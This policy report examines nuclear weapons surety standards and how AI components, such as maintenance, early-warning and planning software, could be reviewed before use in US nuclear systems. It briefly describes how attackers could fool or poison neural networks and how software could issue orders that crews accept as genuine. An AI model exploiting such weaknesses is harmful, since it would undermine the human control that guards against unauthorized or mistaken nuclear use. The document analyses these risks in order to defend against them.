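# Nuclear weapons safety engineering as a framework for introducing AI

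## Nuclear surety, learning systems and where the two now meet

Nuclear weapons safety engineering is the practice of designing, testing and handling nuclear weapons so that they do not explode through accident, error or unauthorized use, but still work when a proper order is given. Over some seventy years, the United States has developed design rules, certification procedures, code locks, two-person rules and personnel screening for this purpose. Its armed forces now want to use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks around the same weapons, such as predicting which missile parts will fail, telling real launches from false alarms, and drafting plans. Anyone deciding whether to allow such software in a nuclear system starts from rules that engineers wrote for switches, wiring and programs whose behavior was specified in advance.

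### Always, never and surety

Those rules serve the always/never requirement. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the official handbook on nuclear matters, a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President has authorized it and must never detonate otherwise. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, calls the first half positive control (the assurance that forces will carry out an authorized order) and the second negative control (the assurance that nothing happens without one). The two are in tension because a lock that stops an unauthorized order can also stop an authorized one.

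Surety means the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. Safety protects a weapon against hazards in its surroundings, such as fire or a crash. Security protects it against theft, sabotage and unauthorized access. Control covers the measures that direct nuclear forces and guard against unauthorized use. Some official definitions add reliability, the probability that the weapon performs as designed.

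The handbook distinguishes safety from reliability, which matters a good deal for AI. Reliability concerns what must work, while safety concerns how things fail, including in conditions where nobody expects the weapon to work. Engineers therefore require a weapon to stay fully reliable in normal environments, meaning the conditions of storage, transport and use. In abnormal environments, such as a lightning strike, a shipboard fire or an aircraft accident, it may break but must not produce a nuclear explosion. AI developers usually report accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, which measures reliability. It doesn't show whether a model that is right 99.9 percent of the time fails harmlessly or disastrously in the remaining cases.

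### The four standards

The main public statement of what surety requires is the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), known by its number as DoD Instruction 3150.02. It took effect on December 17, 2024, and contains four standards. They use a vocabulary of stages: pre-arming sets a weapon up so that later steps can start the sequence toward detonation, arming readies it so that a fuzing signal will operate the firing system, and launching or releasing sends it on its way. In paraphrase, the standards require measures to

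1. prevent a nuclear yield from any weapon that is in an accident or incident, or that a crew has jettisoned;
2. prevent anyone from deliberately pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
3. prevent the same steps from happening inadvertently, in normal environments and in credible abnormal ones;
4. prevent unauthorized access or unauthorized actions, "by physical or digital means", that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to any of those steps without authority.

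The reference to digital means is the notable change. In the Department of Defense press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, Deborah Rosenblum, an acting official, said that the standards had "not substantively changed since they were developed in 1960". The department changed them because its replacements for Cold War weapon systems rely increasingly on digital technology, which brings new vulnerabilities along with its benefits. Changes to the standards take effect only after the department publishes implementing rules and the services revise their own. Until then, the older rules stand. For most of the detail, the instruction cites a safety manual from 2014, which has since been amended.

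The Department of Defense also defines "prevent" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as minimizing the possibility of an undesired event, and adds that the word does not imply absolute assurance. The standards therefore allow for some residual risk, which the handbook quantifies for some hazards.

The instruction does not name AI. It lists "emerging and disruptive technologies" as threats to assess, and it requires the services to certify software, along with people, procedures and equipment, before nuclear operations begin. The term "digital means" is broad enough to include any software, firmware or interface through which someone could gain logical access to a weapon system, so an intruder who tampered with a model would plainly fall under the fourth standard. A model that went wrong without an intruder would seem to fall under the third, as a source of inadvertent action. The glossary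 gives some support for that reading, since the document that sets out a weapon's environments from stockpile to target now covers "physical and digital environments".

All four standards, though, address only the "never" side. A component could satisfy all of them and still delay or garble a proper order. They also barely cover the case of a President who gives a valid order because of a false warning, since the second standard expressly permits what competent authority directs.

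### Who designs, certifies and operates

The Departments of Energy and Defense share the work. In the Department of Energy, the National Nuclear Security Administration and its laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design the warheads and their safety technology. The administration also produces, transports and dismantles the warheads. The Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, holds the weapons for most of their lives. The Air Force operates the land-based missiles and the bombers, and the Navy operates the missile submarines. Each service certifies what its own nuclear units use, and the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition and sustainment approves the safety rules for each weapon system. The two departments are jointly responsible for the interface between a weapon and the aircraft or missile that carries it.

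Orders and warnings travel through a separate network of sensors, people, computers and links called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The commander of US Strategic Command leads the NC3 enterprise, but Hays finds that too many of the responsibilities are still divided among other organizations. A proposal to use AI may therefore go to different organizations, depending on whether the software would be in a warhead, a missile's support equipment or a command post.

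### What a learned component is

In conventional software, a programmer turns a requirement into explicit instructions. If a radar program must tell missiles from other objects, the programmer might write a rule that any object exceeding a certain speed and climbing at a certain rate counts as a missile. Even if the rule is poor, a reviewer can read it, compare it with the requirement, and work out how the program will classify a given radar track before anyone runs it.

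A learned component is software whose behavior comes from training on data. Its developers begin with a general mathematical function containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A small model may have thousands of them and a large one hundreds of billions. The developers collect examples with known answers, here recorded tracks labeled "missile" or "not missile". A training algorithm runs the examples through the function, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the average error. After many rounds, the function makes few errors on the examples, and the developers usually freeze the parameters and put it into use. This is machine learning, which is what most writers on the subject mean by AI, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) says at the outset.

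The reviewer is now in a much weaker position. There is still a loose requirement to label missiles correctly, but nobody has written down what the component should do with each possible input, and the examples stand in for that specification. The reviewer can inspect the parameters but cannot read a rule from them as they could from code. Developers can test the component on examples held back from training, and a good score shows that it handles cases like the ones they collected. The score is far weaker evidence of how the component will handle a new type of missile, a failing sensor or an enemy's decoy. It will still return an answer for such inputs, often with high apparent confidence.

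For the physical parts of a weapon, engineers can define the limits of the normal environment with measurements. The Department of Defense gives the examples of a temperature range and the shock of dropping a container from up to two inches. Engineers have no comparable scale for measuring how far a radar track or a paragraph of text lies from a learned component's training data, or at what distance the component stops being dependable.

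*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that two assumptions behind past safety reviews may fail with AI: that systems behave largely as designed, and that experts can adequately test and validate a technology. The concern is sound, but it applies more to some components than to others. Engineers can test a small classifier that reads a dozen measurements far more thoroughly than a foundation model, a large learned component that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Large language models, which produce text, are the best-known kind of foundation model.

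### Three example components

Three examples will recur throughout. All of them are invented, and none describes an actual program.

The maintenance model uses sensor logs and repair records from missiles to rank parts by how likely they are to break, and technicians decide what to replace. The model sends nothing to the weapon, but it can still cause harm gradually if crews start skipping inspections of parts it ranks as unlikely to break.

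The warning classifier takes tracks from radars and satellites and labels each one as missile or not missile, with a confidence score. Officers see the label before they report to their superiors. The classifier can raise a false alarm or miss an attack, and tuning it to reduce one error generally makes the other more frequent.

The planning assistant is a language model that drafts strike options from a commander's guidance and writes the messages that would transmit a decision. It is the only foundation model of the three, and its output is the hardest to check because a fluent, plausible draft can leave out an option or misstate a constraint.

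Hays lists five functions of NC3, taken from a 2022 policy review. The warning classifier belongs to the first, which covers detection, warning and attack characterization. The planning assistant belongs mainly to the second, nuclear planning, but its message drafting comes close to another function, the receipt and execution of presidential orders. The maintenance model is outside NC3 unless the equipment it monitors is part of the command system.

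### AI in nuclear forces today

Confirmed uses of AI in service are mostly in conventional forces. The defense news site TWZ reported in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) that AI tools already helped the Pentagon monitor domestic airspace, process intelligence and manage maintenance and logistics. In the best recent summary of nuclear uses, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They wrote that some progress continued, such as AI for NC3 cybersecurity, but did not say how much of that was already running.

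*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting their output. But automation need not involve learning, so a radar that follows written rules is not a precedent for the warning classifier.

Plans are much more common. Gen. Anthony Cotton, commander of Strategic Command, said in March 2025 testimony quoted by Hays that the command "will use" AI and machine learning to speed up human decision-making. Cotton also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" them in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that they had not yet been adopted there. Like other officials, Cotton promised to keep a human in the loop. US law and a 2024 understanding with China contain similar commitments in different terms.

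Each of the invented components has a counterpart among these plans:

- **Maintenance.** Col. Ryan Rose of the Space Force proposed at a 2025 symposium, which TWZ covered, to use historical data to predict the upkeep that NC3 systems need. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging* nuclear missiles described a plan for a single AI interface to Minuteman III data, now scattered over some 60 disconnected systems.
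- **Warning.** In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to cut down false missile tracks, Agahi writes, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.
- **Planning.** Cotton said in November 2024 that if a president asked how to carry out a decision, it would be better to return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. The same remarks ruled out a machine that would run the war by itself.

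The Air Force is also merging older mission-planning systems into one real-time collaborative tool, according to *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026), testimony by the general who commands its missiles and bombers. Davis does not present the tool as AI, and it does not count as a planning assistant already in service.

Another proposal comes closer to the launch order than any of these. Maj. Gen. Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told the 2025 symposium that AI should choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the national leadership to the forces that would fire. Neuman argued that a human operator could not tell which of many signal paths an enemy had compromised. Neuman also wanted a human in the loop to check that the transmitted data were correct, because corrupted data would make the output untrustworthy. A person could perhaps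 check the content of a message in this way but, on Neuman's own account, could not check the choice of route.

There is less evidence beyond the stated plans. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an editorial of September 2026, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as "racing" to put AI into nuclear command and control. That is hard to reconcile with this being a low priority, at least for the United States, and Scharre and Depp's account better fits the officials' use of the future tense. But the disagreement is partly about where the nuclear system ends. Shanahan (2026), a retired general who once headed the Pentagon's AI center, argued in a speech, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, that the gravest risks may come from AI in the surrounding systems, which shape what commanders believe and how fast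 they must act. These include intelligence analysis and planning, where the department is adopting AI fastest. Outsiders can only guess how much of their output reaches nuclear commanders.

The public record is mostly American. War on the Rocks reports that official statements from other nuclear powers often present AI as an aid to human decision-makers, but these statements reveal little about what those states have built. The American record also has large gaps. DoD Instruction 3150.02 is public, but the presidential directive behind it and the department's directive on the surety of nuclear command and control are classified. An outsider can therefore read the standards that would apply to a maintenance model for missiles, but not the directive governing the warning classifier and the planning assistant.

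## Tracing which functions an AI component can affect

Before testing an AI component, a reviewer has to establish which functions it can affect. Software that cannot affect whether a weapon arms, launches or returns to a safe state needs much less scrutiny than software that can. The most detailed public method for telling the two apart is critical signal analysis, described in chapter 3 of the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), better known as DAFMAN 91-119. The manual is mandatory for everyone who develops, modifies or buys Air Force nuclear weapon systems. Its 2022 revision predates the current surety standards and reproduces the older ones, which do not mention digital means.

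### From human intent to the weapon

A critical signal is an action or message that deliberately helps ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe again. The Air Force lists seven. Each one starts with human intent, meaning the action of an authorized person, and ends in a change at the weapon.

| Signal | Where it starts | What happens at the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize | An operator enters the code for a permissive action link (a coded lock) or uses a similar mechanism | The lock permits use of the warhead |
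| Prearm | The crew gives its first consent, which it can still reverse, at the start of a nuclear mission | Later steps can now start the sequence toward detonation |
| Launch | An authorized person commands launch | The rocket motors of a ground-launched weapon start |
| Release | An authorized person commands release | The weapon separates from the aircraft |
| Arm | An authorized person acts to arm the weapon | A fuzing signal will now operate the firing system |
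| Navigation validation | An operator enters the target data | The system confirms the target's location before it enables fuzing |
| Safing | An operator or the weapon system itself sends the command | The weapon cannot launch or release, or cannot detonate |

Safing restores protections that the other signals remove. The Air Force treats human intent for safing as implicit, so the weapon system may send the command by itself when it detects a fault that could affect a critical signal, or when a detonation would no longer be what people intended. Software can therefore endanger safety by creating or passing on an unauthorized signal, or by failing to deliver a safing command.

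Take the pre-arming of a bomb on an aircraft. In a simplified system, a crew member moves a consent switch. Cockpit software reads the switch and writes a message, a data bus carries the message through a converter, and a control unit near the weapon reads it and applies the command. All of these items are on the path, but some of them can do no harm. Under the Air Force manual, a component has an impact on a critical signal only if it meets at least one of these conditions:

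- It has a designed ability to interpret the signal, so that it "understands what the Critical Signal means".
- It can alter the signal in a way that wrongly activates a critical function or keeps the system from returning to a safe state. This condition does not apply if the receiver can verify that the signal is intact and valid.

The manual's own example is a converter that changes the pre-arm signal from one digital form to another without interpreting the data, while encryption protects the content. A faulty or sabotaged converter could scramble the message but could not turn it into a different valid command, so it has no safety impact. This depends on the receiver being able to detect changes. Encryption that only hides the content is not enough, because some ciphers let an attacker flip chosen bits of a message without reading it.

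The cockpit software and the control unit interpret the signal, which makes them "nuclear critical software". The label also covers any software that could stop a safing command. The converter is harmless to the pre-arm signal, but if safing commands take the same route, it could block them by breaking down. A reviewer therefore has to repeat the trace for every signal before clearing a component.

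The office responsible for the weapon system has to submit an analysis showing how each critical signal flows, which components lie between human intent and the weapon, what effect each could have, and what protects the signal. The office is also responsible for designing the system so that components that could have an effect need as few updates as possible. Learned software fits this requirement poorly because developers usually improve it by retraining, which counts as an update. Software found to be critical then goes through verification, often by an independent organization.

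### Where learned software complicates the trace

The manual defines software broadly enough to include a trained model. Its definition covers external parameters, configuration files and data files that affect what a weapon system does, so a supplier could hardly argue that a model's parameters are just data, not software.

The phrase "designed ability" is harder to apply, because a large language model can often make sense of a message format that it wasn't designed to interpret and that was absent from its training data. A reviewer who relied on design documents could therefore clear a component that can read and rewrite a signal. It is safer to assume that a foundation model can interpret anything it receives in readable form, and to encrypt and authenticate the signal before it reaches the model.

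A component can also interfere with a signal without being on its path. Programs that share a computer's memory can overwrite each other's data, so the manual suggests putting them on separate single-core processors or using an operating system that strictly partitions memory. Multi-core processors generally do not solve the problem, because their cores share memory and cache. If the maintenance model ran on the same computer as launch software, a fault in one could affect the other even if nobody had connected them.

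The rules also cover some equipment around the weapon, including software that tests the interface with a warhead. They call for support equipment and facility systems that keep weapons out of abnormal environments and do not generate unauthorized signals. Some facility software is exempt, including commercial software that has been on the market for at least five years, "possibly as different versions or releases", if the facility uses it as its makers intended. Long use is reasonable evidence that a conventional program that changes slowly is suitable. But an AI product sold under the same name for five years could qualify even if its developer trained the current model last month. The program office is supposed to analyze whether exempt software is suitable, and the Air Force Safety Center decides which requirements apply, so either could still catch the problem.

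### What people carry across the boundary

The manual exempts aircraft mission-planning software from certification, even though such software prepares target data, which are part of navigation validation. The exemption rests on the operator establishing human intent by entering the data into the weapon system. An AI could therefore choose a route, a time or even a target, and a person could enter that choice into the weapon system without the AI ever interacting with a critical signal.

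The exemption sensibly keeps large planning systems out of a process meant for weapon controls and puts a person between the two. A crew member can catch a mistyped coordinate by comparing the entry with the plan, but that comparison will not reveal a coordinate that is wrong in the plan. The same reasoning appears in a statement of the Pentagon's position quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, which places responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Assigning responsibility this way does not make the operator any better at finding errors.

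The exemption applies only to aircraft, and its stated reason is that a person enters the data. If an upgrade sent plans straight to the weapon system over a data link, that reason would no longer apply. Since the Air Force is already merging older planning systems into a single real-time tool, a reviewer should record where a person enters the data and reassess the exemption whenever that changes.

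Warning data and advice are outside the boundary and not on the list of critical signals, because they come before the human action where the trace begins. The messages that carry a presidential order to a crew also come before that action, unless equipment acts on them directly.

A false alarm in November 1979 shows how much this leaves out. A training tape somehow got into an operational US command-and-control computer and looked like an attack. Herbert Lin of Stanford University argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic exercise reproduces what the sensors would show. Recognizing the mistake required information from outside those data, so an AI that received only the contaminated feed could not have done it. An AI with its own connection to the radars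 and satellites might have done better. If anyone had launched missiles in response, every critical signal could still have worked as designed.

### The boundary in law and pledges

Laws and pledges on AI protect an earlier step, the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their wording varies, and the most important difference is whether they also cover the information used to make that decision.

The broader texts would cover the warning classifier, because warning informs the President's decision, but they require only a person somewhere in the process. In its 2022 nuclear posture review, which Lin quotes, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop whenever an action is "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States used similar wording in a joint paper the same year. The framework that accompanied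 the Biden administration's October 2024 memorandum on AI then prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from such actions, according to Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon*.

The narrower texts cover only the decision itself. According to the Chinese account that Lin quotes, Biden and President Xi Jinping stressed in November 2024 the need for human control, "instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A Senate committee's draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Either text would probably allow an AI to write a recommendation for a person to approve.

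Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would go further and forbid using AI to select nuclear targets. Unlike the committee's draft, it would therefore cover some of the planning assistant's work. However, the bill also lists nuclear target selection among the uses that a senior official may approve after testing, and Congress would have to reconcile that with the ban.

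Only some of these texts have legal force today. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the October 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". On the natural reading, this also ended the framework's prohibition. The public text does not replace the prohibition or mention nuclear weapons. It calls for a classified annex on sensitive issues within 90 days, but outsiders cannot tell whether the annex contains a nuclear rule.

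NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance under varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, need only stay safe in abnormal environments. A model that kept producing labels after half its sensors had failed might count as robust under the memorandum and still be dangerous.

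Section 1638 of the U.S. Congress' *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* (2024), the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, is the provision on AI and human control of nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 did not repeal it, because a President cannot repeal a statute by memorandum. A reviewer should apply the section's enacted wording rather than the usual shorthand of "a human in the loop".

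The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, is less settled. The current version, from January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that the Arms Control Association notes has never been clearly defined. NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to warn of the risks of a rapid rewrite and ask what would protect against shorter testing or weaker human judgment. The update was still pending on July 24, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for limited changes. Anyone relying on the 2023 text should check for a newer version.

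The fiscal 2027 provisions were still proposals in mid-October. The full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

The Biden-Xi statement and the 2022 joint paper are political commitments that no court or inspector enforces. Lin doubts that states could verify anything stronger. Satellites can observe missile silos, but nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it runs, and a determined state could disguise that code from inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) nevertheless calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. If Lin is right about verification, the most dependable safeguards will be those a country would want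 for its own protection, whatever its rivals do.

### Whether to keep learned components out

Lin's article offers five principles for such choices. In paraphrase:

1. People remain the most important element of nuclear command and control.
2. The risks and benefits of AI depend on a country's nuclear posture, including its forces, doctrine and command arrangements.
3. Countries are very unlikely to reach acceptable international agreements limiting AI in this field.
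4. Each country can reduce the risks of its own nuclear uses of AI by choosing them carefully.
5. AI could strengthen human control in some settings.

Under the fourth principle, Lin gives six conditions that make a use of AI less risky: the stakes are low, industry is pursuing something similar, people have time to review the output, there is a clear ground truth to test it against, the rest of the system can work without the AI, and an independent mechanism can limit the worst consequences of failure.

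These conditions support a simple rule that learned components should stay out of surety-critical functions, meaning any place where they could affect a critical signal. If a model judged whether a pre-arm message was genuine, for example, the stakes would be extremely high, there might be no time for review, and the weapon could not proceed without the model's answer. That answer would have a ground truth, since a message is either genuine or not, but a conventional cryptographic check already provides it, and engineers can inspect how the check works. Most critical functions are similarly simple yes-or-no decisions, so a learned component would add uncertainty and little benefit. The rule would also be fairly easy to enforce, because program offices already have to trace every critical signal. In warheads, physical isolation can reinforce it.

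Lin does not exclude AI outright. In Lin's view, the six conditions cannot be combined into a single score, and a use becomes more advisable as it meets more of them. Under the fifth principle, Lin suggests using AI for access control, for example to recognize authorized people by the way they walk. Controlling access to weapons is part of surety, although it involves no critical signal, so a ban covering all of surety would rule out such a system even as an extra check alongside guards and locks. A ban limited to components that can affect critical signals is easier to defend.

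The main objection to any such wall is that influence can pass through it indirectly. Lin describes a fully automated chain that begins with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The chain contains no critical signal, and because a human still makes the decision, it technically satisfies a pledge to keep a human in the loop. Yet the leader has no other information to go on, and people often defer too readily to a computer's conclusions (automation bias). Excluding learned components from the weapon would not prevent this indirect influence.

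The objection shows that the rule is insufficient, but it gives no reason to abandon it. For components outside the wall, a reviewer needs to ask whether the person acting on the output could discover an error in the time available, using information that did not pass through the component. The answer depends partly on nuclear posture. If a country plans to launch vulnerable silo-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them, its officers have only minutes to question a warning. They have longer if its forces can survive an attack. A reviewer who asks this question will still miss some indirect effects, because they arise from interactions across the whole system.

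### Sorting the three components

The maintenance model affects no critical signal as long as it runs on a separate computer and does not control test equipment or facility systems. The laws and pledges on nuclear decisions do not cover it. It also meets most of Lin's conditions, since industry uses similar tools, technicians have time to review the rankings, and actual failures show whether the predictions were right. Errors could be more serious than the "minor inconveniences" Lin suggests they might cause if they involve parts meant to prevent an accident, because those parts can sit idle for years and fail without anyone noticing. Crews should keep their scheduled inspections of those parts, and of parts that carry critical signals, whatever the model predicts.

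The warning classifier is also outside the critical signal boundary, although its errors could have far worse consequences. The broader pledges cover it, but the narrower ones probably do not. It does badly on Lin's conditions because officers may have only minutes to review a label, and developers have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train or test it on. They must rely on test launches and simulations instead. At a minimum, a reviewer should require that officers have separate access to the underlying radar and satellite data and regularly practice assessing an attack with the classifier switched off.

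A reviewer has to assess each of the planning assistant's tasks separately. The mission-planning exemption covers drafting strike options for aircraft if a person enters the target data. It does not cover missiles, so the reviewer has to trace how target data get from the draft into the missile. Gillibrand's bill, if it passed, would forbid the assistant from selecting targets for either aircraft or missiles.

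Drafting messages is the assistant's most sensitive task. If an officer reads the draft and composes the order separately, the assistant remains upstream of any critical signal. If its text goes directly to equipment that acts on it, the assistant is interpreting and generating the critical signal, which makes it nuclear critical software. The simplest remedy is to stop using the assistant to draft messages. An officer could instead choose among approved options, and a conventional program could write the order from fixed templates.

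## Weighing wrongful use against failure to respond

Once a reviewer knows which functions a component can affect, the next step is to ask how it affects each half of the always/never requirement. The reviewer has to weigh the two effects separately because the four surety standards address only the "never" half. In Instruction 3150.02, the Department of Defense tells officials to consider how any decision about safety, security or control affects the other two, but it addresses the ability to respond mainly in qualifying phrases such as "consistent with operational requirements".

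### Assertive and delegative command

The political scientist Peter Feaver named the tension between preventing wrongful use and ensuring a response the always/never dilemma. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers note that political leaders wanted nuclear weapons to be available even after a surprise attack. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than conventional ones, which turns the dilemma into a trilemma.

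Feaver distinguishes two ways of organizing command. Under assertive control, political leaders keep both the decision and the physical means of use to themselves, for example by storing warheads apart from missiles or fitting permissive action links. This favors "never", but it slows the response, and an enemy might disable the whole force by killing the leaders or cutting their communications. Under delegative control, military commanders hold weapons they can fire, which favors "always" but leaves the commanders' own discipline as the main barrier to wrongful use.

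Real command arrangements mix delegative and assertive control, and the mix changes over time. Every state has to delegate eventually, because officers, not presidents, fire the weapons, so the important difference between states is when they delegate. Narang (2020) expects some states to alter their command arrangements as a crisis unfolds, and War on the Rocks describes states moving "back and forth between delegative and assertive postures" over the years. A reviewer should therefore assess an AI component at every level of alert, because software that can do little harm while warheads are in storage may be dangerous once crews have mated them to missiles.

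In 1957 President Eisenhower authorized the US armed forces to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances if there was no time for a presidential decision. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held authority to launch between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Pre-delegation cost almost nothing compared with building communications that could survive any attack. But it could not work if only the President could unlock the weapons, so a commander with this authority necessarily also had the means to make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone further down the chain. The government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these arrangements in 1976, and the public does not know whether any remain.

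The same test applies to software. If a planning assistant or message-routing program could produce an order that crews would accept as genuine, it would have the power of a pre-delegated commander, whatever its official role. Pre-delegation also required leaders to write instructions for situations they could barely imagine and to decide how much room for interpretation to leave. Developers who train a model to carry out a leader's wishes have the same difficulty, but they use training examples instead of written instructions.

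### Three meanings of "positive control"

Scholars such as Narang, like Hays, use "positive control" for the "always" half alone and pair it with negative control.

Officials use "positive control" more broadly than scholars do. The Department of Defense describes surety as keeping weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", and the handbook's passage on custody requires whoever holds a weapon to secure it so that positive control is never lost. There the phrase mostly refers to keeping unauthorized people away, which scholars would call negative control. A contractor who says an AI product "improves positive control" could mean either, and a reviewer should ask which.

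The third meaning is historical. Positive Control was a Strategic Air Command procedure for launching bombers on warning without committing them to attack.

### What happens when no message arrives

Bombers on the ground were vulnerable, so the Air Force wanted them in the air before anyone knew whether a warning was real. Its chief of staff explained the method to the Joint Chiefs in a March 1958 paper, then top secret, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. On an alert, crews would take off and fly toward their targets, then turn for home at a set point unless they had received the word "go". The Air Force first called this procedure Fail Safe, but the name had changed to Positive Control by the meeting held around the end of May and recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security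 Council*. Crews who received the order still had to check it with their base, according to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*.

The important feature is that crews were to return if they heard nothing. In Air Force tests the go word reached 95 percent of the aircraft. At that rate, one crew in twenty would have flown home with its bombs in a real war. If crews had instead continued unless recalled, and recall messages had failed equally often, a false alarm would have sent one bomber in twenty on to its target. The same rate of radio failure could then have started a war instead of only weakening a retaliation.

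The default risked a failure to respond if the attack order came late. Eisenhower asked whether bombers could wait at the turning point so that a late order could still reach them. The Joint Chiefs answered that the war plans already used most aircraft at their maximum range, so only a small percentage had fuel to circle. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) describes the bombers as orbiting until they received orders, which cannot have been true of most of the force in 1958. The description fits the airborne alert flights that began that September, in which B-52 crews refueled in the air, according to the National Security Archive.

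A safe default did not remove all the danger, because the Air Force could decide what its own crews did when they heard nothing but could not control how Soviet officers interpreted the takeoffs. In his memorandum, the chief of staff promised a launch without "the slightest risk" if the alert proved false. Deputy Defense Secretary Quarles was more careful at the council meeting, conceding that each side would have some intelligence about the other's flights and that this involved a certain risk.

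Ballistic missiles allow no such arrangement, because nobody can recall them after launch. Burr reports that in 1960, National Security Council planners doubted that US doctrine would permit launching missiles solely on information from a warning system. They preferred to wait for sensors to confirm explosions. The United States nevertheless added a launch-on-warning option to its war plan in 1979. Under that option, any error in the warning has to be caught before launch, which leaves fewer chances to catch it.

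The Department of the Air Force applies the bombers' default to software. Except for safing commands, a critical signal for using a weapon must start with an authorized person's action. A program that counts down and proceeds unless someone presses "cancel" would therefore break the rule, however long the countdown. A person who does nothing may agree, but may also be dead, cut off or looking at another screen.

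For functions that don't involve critical signals, developers may prefer software that proceeds by default because it saves time. For example, the planning assistant might forward its draft to the next headquarters after two minutes unless an officer stops it. The software rule might not cover that feature, but the reviewer should still find out what the assistant does when the officer doesn't respond, the link fails or the model crashes.

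### How AI shifts the balance

AI can strengthen positive control. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, expect automation to process warning information faster and to help launch orders get through damaged communications. Both uses also put more software between the sensors, the leader and the crews, and each addition creates another way for a false or unauthorized order to arise. Horowitz and colleagues note that an attacker can craft inputs that a neural network misidentifies with high confidence, or can corrupt the data from which it learns. A communications network that delivers genuine orders faster will also speed up any forged order that passes its checks.

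Yet reducing one risk does not have to increase the other. In 1958 the Air Force expected better communications to bring the share of bombers receiving the go word close to 100 percent. That would have made retaliation more certain without making an attack in response to a false alarm more likely. AI could have a similar effect where it improves warning information. Agahi describes software that compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with signatures from past launches, and software that looks for odd patterns in sensor readings. If the second kind reveals a faulty sensor, officers can discount the sensor's false alarms and technicians can repair it before it misses a real threat.

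Horowitz and colleagues conclude that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable, reduce accidents and give leaders more time. But by automation they generally mean systems that follow rules written by people, and their evidence from other fields, such as airliner autopilots and nuclear power plants, comes from systems of that kind. In 2019 they thought learned systems were too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. Learned systems have become far more capable since then, but a good record for autopilots is still weak evidence about how a learned component fails. Agahi argues that a model may also identify a launch correctly but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether it is a threat.

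The benefit of extra time also depends on how commanders use it. If a classifier saves three minutes, a President can use them to check the warning. But planners could come to rely on those minutes and fill them with other tasks. The President would then be no better off, and the system could not work without the classifier.

Horowitz and colleagues expect that the states least sure they could retaliate after a first strike will accept the most risk. They also suggest that a government afraid of a coup might automate its forces so that a few trusted people could control them. Such automation would be an extreme form of assertive control, and it would remove officers who might question a mistaken order.

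A reviewer can separate the maintenance model's effect on readiness from its effect on accident risk by checking which parts it gets wrong. Good predictions about engines keep more missiles ready, while a missed fault in a safety device makes an accident more likely. A single accuracy figure would combine the two. The planning assistant could help a President respond before communications fail, but if its drafts tended to leave out the option of waiting, it would make nuclear use more likely even if it never sent an unauthorized order.

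### Automated threats

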